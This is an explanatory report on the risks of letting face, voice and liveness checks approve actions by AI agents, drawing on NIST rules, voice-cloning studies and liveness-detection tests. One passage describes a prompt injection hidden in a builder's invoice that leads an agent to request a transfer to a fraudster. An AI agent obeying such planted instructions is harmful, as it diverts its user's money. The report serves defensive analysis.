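# Risks of letting face, voice and location checks unlock AI agent permissions

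## How a sensor reading becomes a permission

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as paying a bill, sending a message or unlocking a door. A sensor gate is a rule that grants a permission only when a camera, microphone, fingerprint reader or location signal gives the required reading. Phones and banks have used these gates for years, and companies now use them to control access to AI too. Some agents can act only after their user passes a face or fingerprint check, and some AI models' restricted capabilities are available only to people who have shown an ID document and a selfie. The protection a gate gives depends on how often someone can fool the check, who it wrongly rejects, and what a pass proves about the action that follows.

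An agent that manages a household's bills might find a builder's invoice and prepare a $900 transfer. The owner's phone then shows the payee and the amount and turns on its front camera. The owner looks at the screen, the phone accepts the face, and the money leaves the account.

Real products already come close to the invented household. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's new payment service for agents, requires a security check for every purchase, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026). Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that users see the items, the total and the card before they approve with something like Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Banks have been more cautious, and four of the largest in the United States will not let an outside agent move a customer's money on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let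 Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

### From the camera to the payment

Between the owner's glance and the builder's $900 lie five steps: capture, comparison, liveness detection, a policy decision and the agent's action.

During capture, a camera turns the face into data. The simplest failure is an unusable reading, because the room is dark or, with a fingerprint reader, the finger is wet. A more serious failure is when an attacker feeds the system an image that didn't come from the camera.

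The phone then compares the fresh sample with one stored during set-up. This is called biometric verification, and it tests whether a sample matches the stored sample of one claimed person, rather than searching many people's samples to identify someone. It can match a stranger or fail to match the owner. Even an accurate comparison gives the wrong answer if the stored face belongs to somebody else who had the phone during set-up, and the comparison can't detect that mistake.

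Liveness detection tests whether the sample comes from a living person present at the sensor. It may look for movement, or ask the person to blink or turn their head. Systems need this test because the comparison alone would accept a good photograph of the owner. The liveness test can also make mistakes, either passing a fake or rejecting a real face in odd light. Some systems run it before the comparison, and others run the two together.

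All of this yields a yes or a no about a face. A policy must separately determine whether this person may send the $900 to this payee from this account. Identity engineers keep the two decisions apart. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines authentication as the process by which people demonstrate that they are the subscriber behind an account, and authorising as deciding to grant access. A badly designed gate treats any match as permission. A milder version of the same fault is a match that unlocks too much, such as an hour of payments when the owner meant to approve only one.

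The action comes last, after the check and outside the sensor's view. The agent might pay the wrong account or pay twice. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for limiting what agents may do, describes several ways an approval can fail simply because time passes. A message can still be in the queue after someone has withdrawn its approval or the contact details have changed. A retry can repeat an operation when nobody knows the outcome of the first attempt. Payment of the builder's invoice, approved at breakfast, could go out at noon, after the owner has rung the builder to dispute the bill.

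### Error rates and the threshold

A face comparison does not produce a yes or a no by itself. It produces a score for how alike two samples are, and the designer picks a threshold above which the system accepts. Two error rates follow from that choice. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of a person with their own stored sample that the system wrongly rejects. With t as the threshold:

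false match rate = P(score ≥ t, given two different people)

false non-match rate = P(score < t, given the same person)

Raising the threshold t makes the system less likely to accept a stranger but more likely to reject the owner. To see by how much, suppose a hypothetical system in which strangers score 40 on average against the owner's stored face and the owner scores 90. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.

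| Threshold | Strangers accepted | Owner refused |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 70 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| 80 | 0.003% | 15.9% |

The best row depends on what the check protects. A threshold of 60 might be sensible for a phone that holds holiday photos, and one nearer 80 for approving large transfers.

Standards bodies fix the false match rate first and then consider the resulting false non-match rate. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for US government online services, require a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. The invented system reaches one in 10,000 at a threshold of about 77, where it refuses its owner in roughly 10% of comparisons, twice the recommended limit. No threshold meets both targets. Only a better camera or algorithm, which would push the two curves further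 apart, can lower both error rates together.

NIST also requires one fixed threshold for everybody because it considers separate thresholds for each demographic group infeasible. But error rates differ between groups. If strangers in one group tend to get higher match scores with each other than strangers in other groups do, the designer has to raise the threshold for all users to protect that group, and the system then refuses everyone more often.

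A quoted error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or transactions. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of an industry body that certifies login technology, defines an attempt as leading to one comparison, while a transaction may contain several attempts and ends when the user gets an answer. FIDO measures its false accept and false reject rates over transactions. If the invented owner gets two attempts per transaction and the attempts are independent, the 10% refusal rate drops to 1%. Allowing the second attempt also roughly doubles a stranger's chance of getting in.

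A bigger problem with the false match rate is that laboratories measure it with "zero-effort impostors", people who present their own face against somebody else's stored sample without any attempt at disguise. FIDO's rules state that the resulting figure gives no information about a dedicated attack, and NIST gives the same reason for not accepting a biometric match on its own. So "one in 10,000" is a fair guide to whether a random person who picks up the phone can pay the builder, but not to whether a thief with the owner's photographs can.

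### Fakes in front of the sensor and fakes behind it

Deliberate attacks on a gate fall into two classes, and defences against one may do nothing about the other.

In a presentation attack, the attacker presents a fake, such as a photo, mask or recording, to a sensor that is working normally. Liveness detection is the defence, and its main measure is the attack acceptance rate, the share of attack attempts that the liveness test classes as genuine. The international standard for such tests abbreviates this rate as APCER. Certification schemes often use a related measure for the whole system, the share of impostor attacks that get past both the comparison and the liveness test. For biometric components in login devices, FIDO's lowest certification level allows up to 15% for a given type of fake, and its highest allows up to 7%. NIST recommends staying under 7%.

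These ceilings are much looser than the one in 10,000 for strangers. A component could meet FIDO's top level and still accept prepared fakes at nearly 700 times the rate for strangers who aren't trying to deceive it. At that level, FIDO also requires 245 test subjects for the false accept and false reject rates but only 15 for the attack tests, though laboratories must try fourteen types of fake. Products may do much better or worse than the ceilings, as laboratory tests of face liveness detection have found.

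In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false data into the system in place of the sensor's output. This data may be a deepfake, which is a face, video or voice generated or altered with AI to pass as a real person. A liveness test that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen won't detect the fake, because the attacker used neither. Evidence about the path the data took helps against this attack. NIST recommends that a service establish the integrity of the sensor and the device around it, for example by having the sensor authenticate itself. It requires sensor authentication when the comparison happens on a central server instead of on the user's own device.

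Injection is worrying mainly because it scales. A mask has to be made and carried to a sensor, whereas Biometric Update's *Injection Attack Detection Market Report and Buyers Guide* (2026) states that injection lets fraudsters scale up through software. A buyers' guide has an interest in making the threat sound large, but the reasoning is sound because copying a file takes almost no effort. NIST likewise prefers comparison on the user's device because a central server offers more scope for large attacks.

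Certification programs have been slow to cover injection attacks. FIDO's table of required rates has no entry for them. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, added criteria for detecting injection only with the latest revision of those guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. A buyer who reads "certified liveness detection" on a product sheet should therefore ask which types of attack the laboratory tested.

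### Why small rates grow

People go through these checks many times, and attackers rarely stop after one refusal. The following numbers are invented and assume that each attempt is independent.

Suppose that a liveness test has an attack acceptance rate of 5%, that the fake is good enough to pass the comparison, and that the gate allows five tries. The chance that all five fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.774. The chance of entry is what remains:

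1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226, or 22.6%

The retry limit matters as much as the liveness test. NIST permits five consecutive failures before it requires a delay, or ten if the system has liveness detection that meets its requirements. If a check stops 95% of attempts, an attacker has more than a one in five chance of getting in within five tries, and a 40.1% chance within ten.

Now take the owner's side. Suppose that the gate wrongly refuses its rightful user in 2% of checks, and that a busy agent asks for ten approvals a day:

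1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183, or 18.3%

The owner is wrongly refused at least once on almost one day in five. Somebody who uses the same check once a day, to open a banking app, would be wrongly refused about once every seven weeks. The difference is that the agent needs approval much more often.

The assumption that tries are independent is convenient but probably false. Repeated tries with the same photograph tend to give the same result. In the extreme case where 5% of photographs always succeed and the rest never do, trying one photograph five times leaves the attacker's chance at 5%. An attacker who learns something from each refusal would do better than the formula predicts. The system also refuses some legitimate users more often than others. Even if the average refusal rate is 2%, one person may be refused 10% of the time, and with ten checks a day that person has a 65% chance of at least one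 refusal each day.

The fallback after the last failed try deserves as much attention as the rates. FIDO gives the example of a device that allows five biometric transactions and then falls back on another method, such as a PIN or password. NIST requires services to always offer an alternative that is not biometric. Without one, a person whose face the system cannot read loses access altogether. But the alternative is also a second way in, so someone who knows the owner's PIN may be able to approve the builder's $900 without a face check.

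### When the inferred answer and the true one differ

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of security risks in agents that take in sound, give a compact definition of what it means for such a gate to fail. The system receives a signal x in a context c. From these it infers two things, the source of the signal (who spoke) and the intended addressee (whether the speech was meant for the agent). In the survey's notation, a hat marks an inferred value and a star marks the truth:

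(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

Here G is whatever does the inferring, ŝ is the inferred source and d̂ the inferred addressee. A policy P then decides whether to allow a requested operation u. It returns 1 for "allow" and 0 for "refuse":

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

a* = P(s*, d*, u, c)

The first line is the system's decision. The second is the decision the same policy would have made if it had known the true source and addressee. A security failure occurs when â = 1 and a* = 0.

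Suppose a kitchen assistant picks up "pay the builder" in what it identifies as the owner's voice. If the words came from a recording, s* is not the owner, and the true values would have led to a refusal. If the owner was speaking to a spouse, the source is right but the addressee is wrong. The definition's chief merit is that it counts both cases as failures, since a speaker check that identified every voice correctly would still miss the second. In a face gate, the rough counterpart of the addressee is the request the person was looking at when the camera captured them.

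The opposite error is a wrongful refusal, where â = 0 and a* = 1. Wang and colleagues do not class it as a security failure, though it may matter more to the person locked out.

The definition also assumes that the policy, P, is sound. P appears in both lines, so if the rule lets anyone in the house spend any amount, a teenager's large purchase gives â = 1 and a* = 1, and the formula counts no error. Agents create a harder problem. The builder's invoice could contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that an agent reads or hears, which the agent then follows. In that case, the agent requests a transfer to a fraudster, and the owner, trusting the agent, looks at the phone. If the "source" is the person whose face the camera saw, s* is the owner, who is allowed to send money, so a* = 1. If the source is whoever wrote the instruction behind the transfer, s* is the fraudster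 and a* = 0. Wang and colleagues include injected instructions among the failures that their formula covers, which suggests the second reading, but a face sensor provides evidence only about whose face the camera saw.

### Four claims that a pass may seem to prove

A transfer is in order only if four claims are true: the person is the phone's owner, they are live, they intend this transfer, and they are entitled to make it. When the phone accepts the owner's face, people naturally feel that all four have been confirmed, but the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

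The comparison gives real but probabilistic evidence of who is there, and that evidence depends on the threshold and on an honest set-up. It is weaker evidence than a secret would be, because anyone can see a face. NIST notes that biometric characteristics are not secrets and that others can often obtain them without consent. It therefore allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the user holds, and does not allow voice comparison at all.

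The liveness test is the evidence that the person is live, and its attack acceptance rate indicates how much to doubt that evidence. Even a perfect test would establish very little beyond presence, because a person who is being threatened or deceived is still alive and in front of the camera. The FIDO Alliance notes in its definitions that presentation attack detection cannot be used to infer a person's intent.

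Face checks are weakest at showing intent, which is the claim that matters most for agents. NIST observes that a front-facing camera can be expected to capture its owner's face while they are doing something else, so a face image does not necessarily show that the person meant to authenticate. In such cases, NIST requires an explicit act, such as tapping a button. That rule is sensible, but a tap shows only that someone answered a prompt, not that they read the payee's name. Gervais (2026), in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask*, argues that a check on an agent's request has to link deliberate approval to a specific action, which for the builder's invoice means paying $900 to the named payee.

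Frequent prompts weaken that link. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post on identity for AI agents, warns of consent fatigue, in which users who are asked too often click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. The ten approvals a day in the worked example therefore do harm beyond the wrongful refusals, and adding more checks can make each one less useful.

A written policy has to set what a person may do, because a sensor cannot measure entitlement. An office worker whose face matches perfectly may still have no right to pay a supplier more than $500. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for voice, separating the identification of a speaker from the judgement of what that person may control, which they call instruction authority. Zhou and Zhang add that agents need this judgement repeatedly within a single task, since permission at one boundary does not carry over to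 the next. For example, the household's agent may read the owner's bank statements to check that the builder's bill is affordable, but that permission does not extend to sending the statements to the builder, however well the phone recognised the owner's face.

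## Voiceprints on bank and government phone lines

Banks accepted a customer's voice in place of a password long before AI agents could ask for payments. Fortune (2025) reported that the practice became popular for wealthy clients more than a decade ago. Ordinary customers followed. Zillman (2016), in *HSBC Wants Its Customers to Embrace ‘Biometric Banking’*, reported that HSBC was about to offer voice and fingerprint checks to some 15 million people in the UK. The Australian Taxation Office asked callers to say "In Australia my voice identifies me" instead of giving a date of birth, address or password, according to The Conversation's *You’re the voice*.

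Voiceprints appealed because they shortened calls and gave customers one less password to remember. Barclays enrolled all its telephone customers automatically, with a chance to opt out. ITPro's *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking* quotes the bank's Steven Cooper calling each voice "as unique as a fingerprint". Each voice may well be unique, but that offers little protection once software can copy it.

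### From speech to a score

*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, a 2023 study by Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, describes speaker verification as a two-phase process. During enrolment, the customer speaks and the software extracts a voiceprint, a set of numbers that reflects the shape of the vocal tract and larynx as well as habits such as accent and rhythm. On a later call, the software extracts the same kind of numbers from the new speech and compares the two sets.

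One common comparison is cosine similarity, which Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, used in the reference system for a research challenge. For two voiceprints a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the score. Real voiceprints typically have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the stored voiceprint is (3, 4) and the caller's is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A caller with (5, 0) scores 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, the system would accept the first caller and reject the second. Amazon Connect Voice ID, a product for call centres, let the operator set the threshold between 0 and 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*.

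A good clone scores highly because cloning software reproduces many of the features that the voiceprint records. Some phone lines therefore add a spoofing detector, the voice counterpart of liveness detection, which looks for signs of machine-made speech. Amazon's product reported the detector's result as a separate risk score, which AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes. Some lines also require callers to say a random phrase and use speech recognition to check the words. This stops a thief from replaying an old recording but not from using a clone, which can speak any phrase.

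The bank compares voices on its own server but doesn't control the caller's microphone, so an attacker can feed fake audio directly into the call without playing it aloud. NIST's defense against these injection attacks is a sensor that authenticates itself, which ordinary phone calls don't have. Phone networks also remove the higher frequencies, so software that detects fake voices has less to analyze.

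### Reporters who cloned their own voices

In February 2023, the Vice journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice. When the automated line asked why he was calling, he used the clone to answer "Check my balance", according to Futurism. He then typed in his date of birth and used the clone to say the passphrase "my voice is my password", and the bank let him in.

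A Guardian Australia reporter repeated the experiment the next month on Centrelink, Australia's welfare service. A voice clone made from four minutes of audio, together with a customer reference number, opened the reporter's self-service account, according to Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office*. Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication* noted that Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, stated on its website that the system included liveness detection. In a later test, described in BBC's *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, a reporter's voice was cloned from a radio interview.

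These successes show that a clone can pass, but not how often. The Guardian's reporter did not say how many attempts it took. All three testers used their own accounts, so they already had the personal details the line required. A thief would have to find those details, but a date of birth is often easy to find, and the BBC test shows that a voice can be cloned from a public broadcast.

### Success rates in the Waterloo study

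Kassis and Hengartner tested 474 cloned recordings of 48 people against five speaker verification systems, including Amazon's, and 14 spoofing detectors. They then modified the clones to remove signs of machine speech and tested them again. The table shows the share of recordings that each kind of system accepted in a single attempt.

| Target | Ordinary clones | Modified clones |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Connect Voice ID, voice match only | 69.2% | 65.3% |
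| The other four voice matchers | 59.9–99.8% | 75.1–100% |
| Most robust detector | 1.9% | 11.6% |
| The other 13 detectors | 1.9–4.0% | 12.0–65.8% |
| Most robust detector, over a phone line | 1.5% | 6.0% |

The voice matchers rarely rejected even ordinary clones, so almost all the protection came from the detectors. These stopped at least 96% of ordinary clones, but every one of them stopped a much smaller share of the modified clones. Only eight of the 14 detectors worked acceptably over a phone line, and seven of those eight accepted between 22% and 57% of the modified clones there.

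In the study, attacks on a complete system with a voice matcher, a detector and a check of the spoken words succeeded 5% to 92% of the time within three attempts and 10% to 99% within six, depending on the combination. News reports led with the 99%, which applies to the weakest combination.

Kassis and Hengartner calculated these rates from single attempts, not from observed runs of three or six calls. They assumed that attempts are independent, so a 99% success rate within six attempts corresponds to about 57% for one. The true rates for three or six attempts would be lower if repeated attempts tend to fail together. Kassis and Hengartner also chose the 474 recordings by ear from several thousand, which favours the attacker. But the software that made those clones dates from 2019 or earlier, and today's attackers have better tools.

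Amazon's system had no spoofing detector when the researchers first tested it, and the company added one after they reported their findings. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* cites the university's announcement that, in a test of Amazon's authentication system, the success rate was 10% in one four-second attack and over 40% in less than thirty seconds. These figures are consistent, since five independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance of at least one success.

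Bank staff might not catch a clone by listening to the recording afterwards. In the study's listening test, 20 people compared pairs of recordings. They judged a modified clone and the real person to be different speakers only half the time, compared with 74% of the time for recordings of two different people. The test was small, but its participants knew that some recordings were machine-made, which a busy call handler might not suspect.

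### Detectors and unfamiliar voice generators

The Waterloo recordings came from the 2019 edition of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in which research teams compete to detect machine-made speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, which had 53 teams. In one track, systems only have to judge whether a recording is genuine. In the other, which imitates a phone line, they must accept the claimed speaker and reject both clones and other people. The organisers' reference voice matcher had an error rate of about 5% between real speakers and much higher rates against clones, which shows why both tasks matter.

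The detection track used 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. The fakes came from 16 types of attack, none of which the teams had seen in training. A simple way to score a detector is the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where it rejects genuine speech as often as it accepts fakes. The organisers ranked teams by a weighted cost instead, because the two errors do not matter equally:

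cost = β × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

They assumed that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording, and that 5% of recordings are fake. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, and dividing 19 by 10 gives β = 1.9.

After the challenge, four of the five best teams that had used outside training data ran their detectors on recordings from other collections. The table shows the lowest and highest equal error rates among the four.

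| Test recordings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, with phone transmission | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from online video and social networks | 6.9% | 14.7% |

The detectors typically made three to six times as many errors on recordings from outside the collection they were built for. Unfamiliar voice generators explain only part of this increase, because the collections also differ in microphones, speakers and compression. The distinction hardly matters to a bank, though, because its calls will include unfamiliar versions of all four.

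Older voice generators can be harder to detect than newer ones. For teams restricted to the official training data, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an older system that joins fragments of recorded speech, and the easiest were two modern voice cloners. More varied training data helped somewhat. When Wang and colleagues trained another detector on different mixtures of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections, the best mixture had an overall error of 12.7%. On one collection, no mixture brought the error below 21.7%.

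The top-ranked detector in the track that allowed outside training data was ranked using a threshold chosen afterwards, when the organisers knew which recordings were fake. At the threshold set in advance, it would have accepted every recording or rejected every one. Simply rescaling its scores largely fixed this, but a bank has to find such a fault before using the detector on real calls.

Even a detector with a well-chosen threshold would wrongly flag many genuine callers, because fraud is rare. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that roughly one in 750 banking calls was flagged as potentially fraudulent in 2024. A bank that receives 11,000 calls a day, about the volume Biometric Update gives for Bank of Ireland, would get about 15 calls from cloned voices if they occurred at that same rate. A detector with a 10% error rate in both directions would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag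 about 1,100 genuine customers. At that level of fraud, the organisers' formula would raise β from 1.9 to about 75, and the bank would have to loosen the threshold and let more clones through.

### Altman's warning and NIST's ban

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference on July 22, 2025 that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints. "That is a crazy thing to still be doing," he said, according to Fortune. "AI has fully defeated that." He predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis".

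Altman's phrase "fully defeated" overstates attackers' measured success rates. The most robust detector in the Waterloo study stopped 94% of modified clones over a phone line, although that figure is for a single attempt and comes from 2023. His remark is easier to defend as a judgement about what should protect a bank account, because a check that lets through 6% of prepared fakes is weak when an attacker can call again or try another customer.

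Evidence of actual losses is thinner. ABA Banking Journal reports that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions grew by a factor of about 20 in 2024, and that banking voice fraud grew by roughly 30% in 2025. But voice fraud includes calls that deceive employees, such as an order from a fake finance chief, which can happen at banks that do not use voiceprints. The figures do not show how often a cloned voice has passed an automated check.

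NIST had already prohibited voice matching in SP 800-63B-4, the authentication volume of its new *Digital Identity Guidelines*, which its review board approved on May 30, 2025. The rule reads, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." It appears among the rules on presentation attacks, which suggests that spoofing was the main reason for it. The same passage permits face recognition with liveness detection but makes no such exception for voice.

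The ban is voluntary for organisations outside the US government, so it does not stop a British bank or the Australian tax office from using voiceprints. The most obvious replacement for voiceprints, a code sent by text message or phone call, is the only method that NIST currently lists as "restricted". An agency may use it only after accepting the risk, and must offer an alternative.

### Who still uses voiceprints, and the case for them

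Three years after Cox's test, Lloyds Bank was still inviting customers to set up Voice ID. The Australian Taxation Office (2026) published a privacy notice in January that covers callers who enrol or verify a voiceprint. Bank of Ireland adopted voice biometrics in 2024, after the journalists' tests, and its retail chief executive said that callers wanted "speed, expertise and security".

The most visible withdrawals from voiceprints have come from suppliers. Amazon set May 20, 2026 as the end of support for Connect Voice ID, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. Amazon recommended a specialist company, Pindrop, and Biometric Update reported that call centres could transfer their callers' existing voice data to it, so this was not a retreat from voiceprints in general. ValidSoft, a competing vendor, also mentions end-of-life announcements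 for Microsoft's Nuance Gatekeeper voice products. In August 2026, however, Microsoft announced a new voice check for call centres.

Defenders of voiceprints argue that banks don't rely on them alone. In a ruling on a complaint against Halifax, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service noted that the bank had several ways to confirm a caller's identity, and that voice recognition was not "suitable or effective for every customer". In the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, Kassis concedes that voice authentication is better than no additional security, and Hengartner urges companies that use voice alone to add stronger checks.

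The strength of this defence depends on what the other checks are. Suppose a clone passes 10% of the time and a thief has the required personal details 30% of the time. If the two are unrelated, the thief gets through in 3% of cases. But a thief who has cloned a customer's voice has probably looked up the customer's date of birth too, which brings the chance closer to 10%. A secret key stored on the customer's phone would help much more, because a thief can't get it by listening to the customer or searching for them online.

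This defence also conflicts with the reasons for adopting voiceprints. Lloyds tells customers that after enrolment they "won't need to remember extra security information", and Australian Government Architecture's *Australian Taxation Office voice authentication solution* describes less reliance on passwords, PINs and security questions as a benefit. A voiceprint saves time if it replaces those checks, but it adds some extra protection only if callers still have to complete them, which makes the call longer.

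Microsoft's new voice biometrics product verifies callers whether they are speaking to an AI agent or a person, and is meant to support self-service transactions, according to Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026). It also offers one-time passwords, but call centres can choose whether to use them.

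## Laboratory tests of face liveness detection

NIST bans voice matching but allows face recognition with a liveness test, so keeping out fakes depends largely on that test. In public evaluations since 2023, the best products have stopped nearly all the fakes tried on them and seldom refused a real person. Most products have done worse, and one that stopped every printed photo missed 42% of another type of fake. The largest evaluation did not include injection attacks.

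### What each method looks for

Passive liveness detection analyses an ordinary photo or short video without requiring the user to do anything. The software looks for traces that a fake leaves in the picture, such as the edge of a sheet of paper, the pixel grid of a screen or the unnaturally even surface of a silicone mask. It needs no special camera and can run on a bank's server, but the picture is its only evidence.

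Other products, which testers call active, require the person to do something, such as blink, turn their head or read out some digits. A correct response is evidence of a live person because nobody could have known the instruction in advance. A printed photo can't respond, and an old recording will probably show the wrong movement. But a deepfake that copies a live person's movements in real time can respond correctly, so movement alone is weak evidence against it.

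A third method uses coloured light. The phone's screen flashes colours in a random order, and the software checks that the face reflects them in that order and with the shading of a curved surface. The order is evidence that the picture is new, and the shading is evidence that the object has the shape of a face. Strong sunlight can drown out the reflections.

Some devices have sensors for depth or infrared light. A depth sensor measures the distance to many points on the face, which reveals that a photo or screen is flat. Infrared helps because skin reflects it differently from paper, and most screens don't emit it. But a well-made mask has roughly the right depth, and many laptops and cheaper phones lack these sensors.

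Published error rates cover some of these methods much better than others. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's large test of passive software. The test excluded methods that rely on prompted movement, changing light, depth or infrared, so its results don't show how well a phone with a depth sensor would protect the builder's $900.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

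In early 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 passive algorithms to NIST, which ran them on about 20,000 stored pictures and videos of attacks and about 21,000 of genuine faces. Some attacks were attempts to impersonate someone, and others were attempts to avoid recognition. Only impersonation matters for a payment gate, because a thief has to pass as the owner.

NIST named only the types of fake that several developers' software detected well, including printed photos, screens and flexible silicone masks. It kept the others unnamed so that developers wouldn't tune their software to them. The fakes that fooled the software most often therefore appear in the results only as numbers.

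For each type of fake, the table gives the share of genuine pictures that an algorithm rejects when its threshold is strict enough to stop 99% of the fakes. The medians come from NIST's rankings of all 82 algorithms.

| Type of fake | Best | Tenth best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, edges usually visible | 0.01% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.6% | 4.7% | 54% |
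| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 36% | 80% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 6.9% | 38% | 92% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 20% | 46% | 93% |

A bank that used the best algorithm could stop nearly all printed photos while turning away almost no genuine customers. With the median algorithm, it would turn away one genuine customer in seven. Against type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm refused one genuine picture in five, and the median algorithm refused almost everybody, which made it useless at this setting.

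The first two rows use the same photos and screens, but NIST cropped or zoomed the second set to hide the frame and the holder's hands. The difference in results suggests many algorithms relied on those clues. One algorithm from CyberLink missed 1.6% of the fakes in the first set and 60% in the second, at a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine pictures.

Success against one type of fake is a poor guide to success against another. At the same 1% refusal rate, an algorithm from ID R&D missed none of the ordinary photos and screens, 2% of the silicone masks, 10% of type 1 fakes, and 42% of types 4 and 7. The company could therefore truthfully advertise an attack acceptance rate of 0% or 42%, depending on which fake it cited.

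Some of the worst scores reflect the scoring method more than the software. One algorithm from iProov failed to process 1.6% of the genuine pictures, and Ngan and colleagues counted every failure as a refusal, so no threshold could bring its refusals down to 1%. The results therefore list it as missing 100% of type 1 attacks. On the stricter measure in the table, the same algorithm ranked first against type 1 attacks.

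Combining algorithms greatly reduced the share of attacks missed for some types of fake. When NIST added together the scores of four strong algorithms, the combination missed 0.4% of type 1 attacks, compared with 7% for the best single algorithm. For type 4 attacks, the share missed fell only from 13% to 10%. NIST chose the four from the top performers in the same test, so a bank choosing algorithms in advance might gain less.

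Video also helped some algorithms. In a small comparison with 79 attack videos and 538 genuine ones, an algorithm from Kasikorn Labs that was set to stop 99% of attacks refused 2% of genuine videos and 19% of genuine still pictures from the same sessions. Other algorithms gained little from video or did worse with it.

NIST has since published *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), which also concerns face fraud but deals with a different problem, morphs. These are ID photos that blend two people's faces so that both can use the same document.

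### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

Stored pictures can't show whether people can follow the instructions on a phone. The US Department of Homeland Security has used volunteers at a facility in Maryland to test products that companies sell or plan to sell. Its 2024 round involved about 660 volunteers, more than 1,200 attacks, six active products and 15 passive ones, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The volunteers used the active products live, while the passive products analysed pictures the testers had already collected.

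The department wanted each product to accept fewer than 3% of attacks and reject fewer than 3% of genuine users. Two active and two passive products stopped every attack. The median error rate on screens and printouts, the simplest fakes in the test, was 2%, but one product's was 88%.

The active products were much better at stopping fakes than at admitting real people. They refused between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. None met the 3% benchmark, while nine of the 15 passive products did. Few people would keep using a product that refuses more than half its genuine users to approve payments, even if it had a good security score.

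The products did worse against more elaborate fakes. The department sorts attacks into three classes. Paravision (2026), a company that took part in the next round, describes these as printouts and screen replays (class A), masks and cut-out photos (class B), and attacks with specialised equipment or costlier materials (class C). In 2024, the testers tried each active product on both iPhones and Android phones, making 12 combinations. Ten met the benchmark for class A, but only six did for classes B and C.

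The 2025 round tested six active and 12 passive products with 645 volunteers. Three active products met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one passive product did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That product, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and refused about 0.5% of genuine users.

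One in 12 of the passive products tested detected attacks adequately, compared with half of the active ones. Paravision's chief product officer, Joey Pritikin, said that the view of passive detection as the weaker option was "simply no longer the case". The company's own result supports that, but the results of other passive products don't. By Paravision's account, the next-best passive product accepted attacks eight times as often as Paravision's did, or about 14% of the time.

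Only one active product, from Idemia Public Security, met every minimum standard. It accepted 3.3% of attacks, refused 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for Paravision's product. Someone who approves ten agent actions a day would spend nearly four minutes on face checks with Idemia's product, compared with 23 seconds with Paravision's. The longer wait may lead people to look for ways to approve several actions at once.

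Another active product stopped every attack but refused 6% of genuine users, one percentage point above the department's limit. The product was probably Identy.io's, because Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* gives the same refusal rate for that company.

The department publishes results under code names and leaves companies to reveal their own, so it is unclear which product earned which result. Companies with good results have a reason to come forward. Idemia announced that its product had caught every attack in 2024, and Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reported the same of ID R&D's. The product with the 88% error rate has not been publicly named. Named results can also go out of date quickly. Idemia's active product stopped every attack in 2024 but accepted 3.3% of attacks in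 2025. The attacks may have become harder to detect, or the product may have changed.

### The same products in poor light

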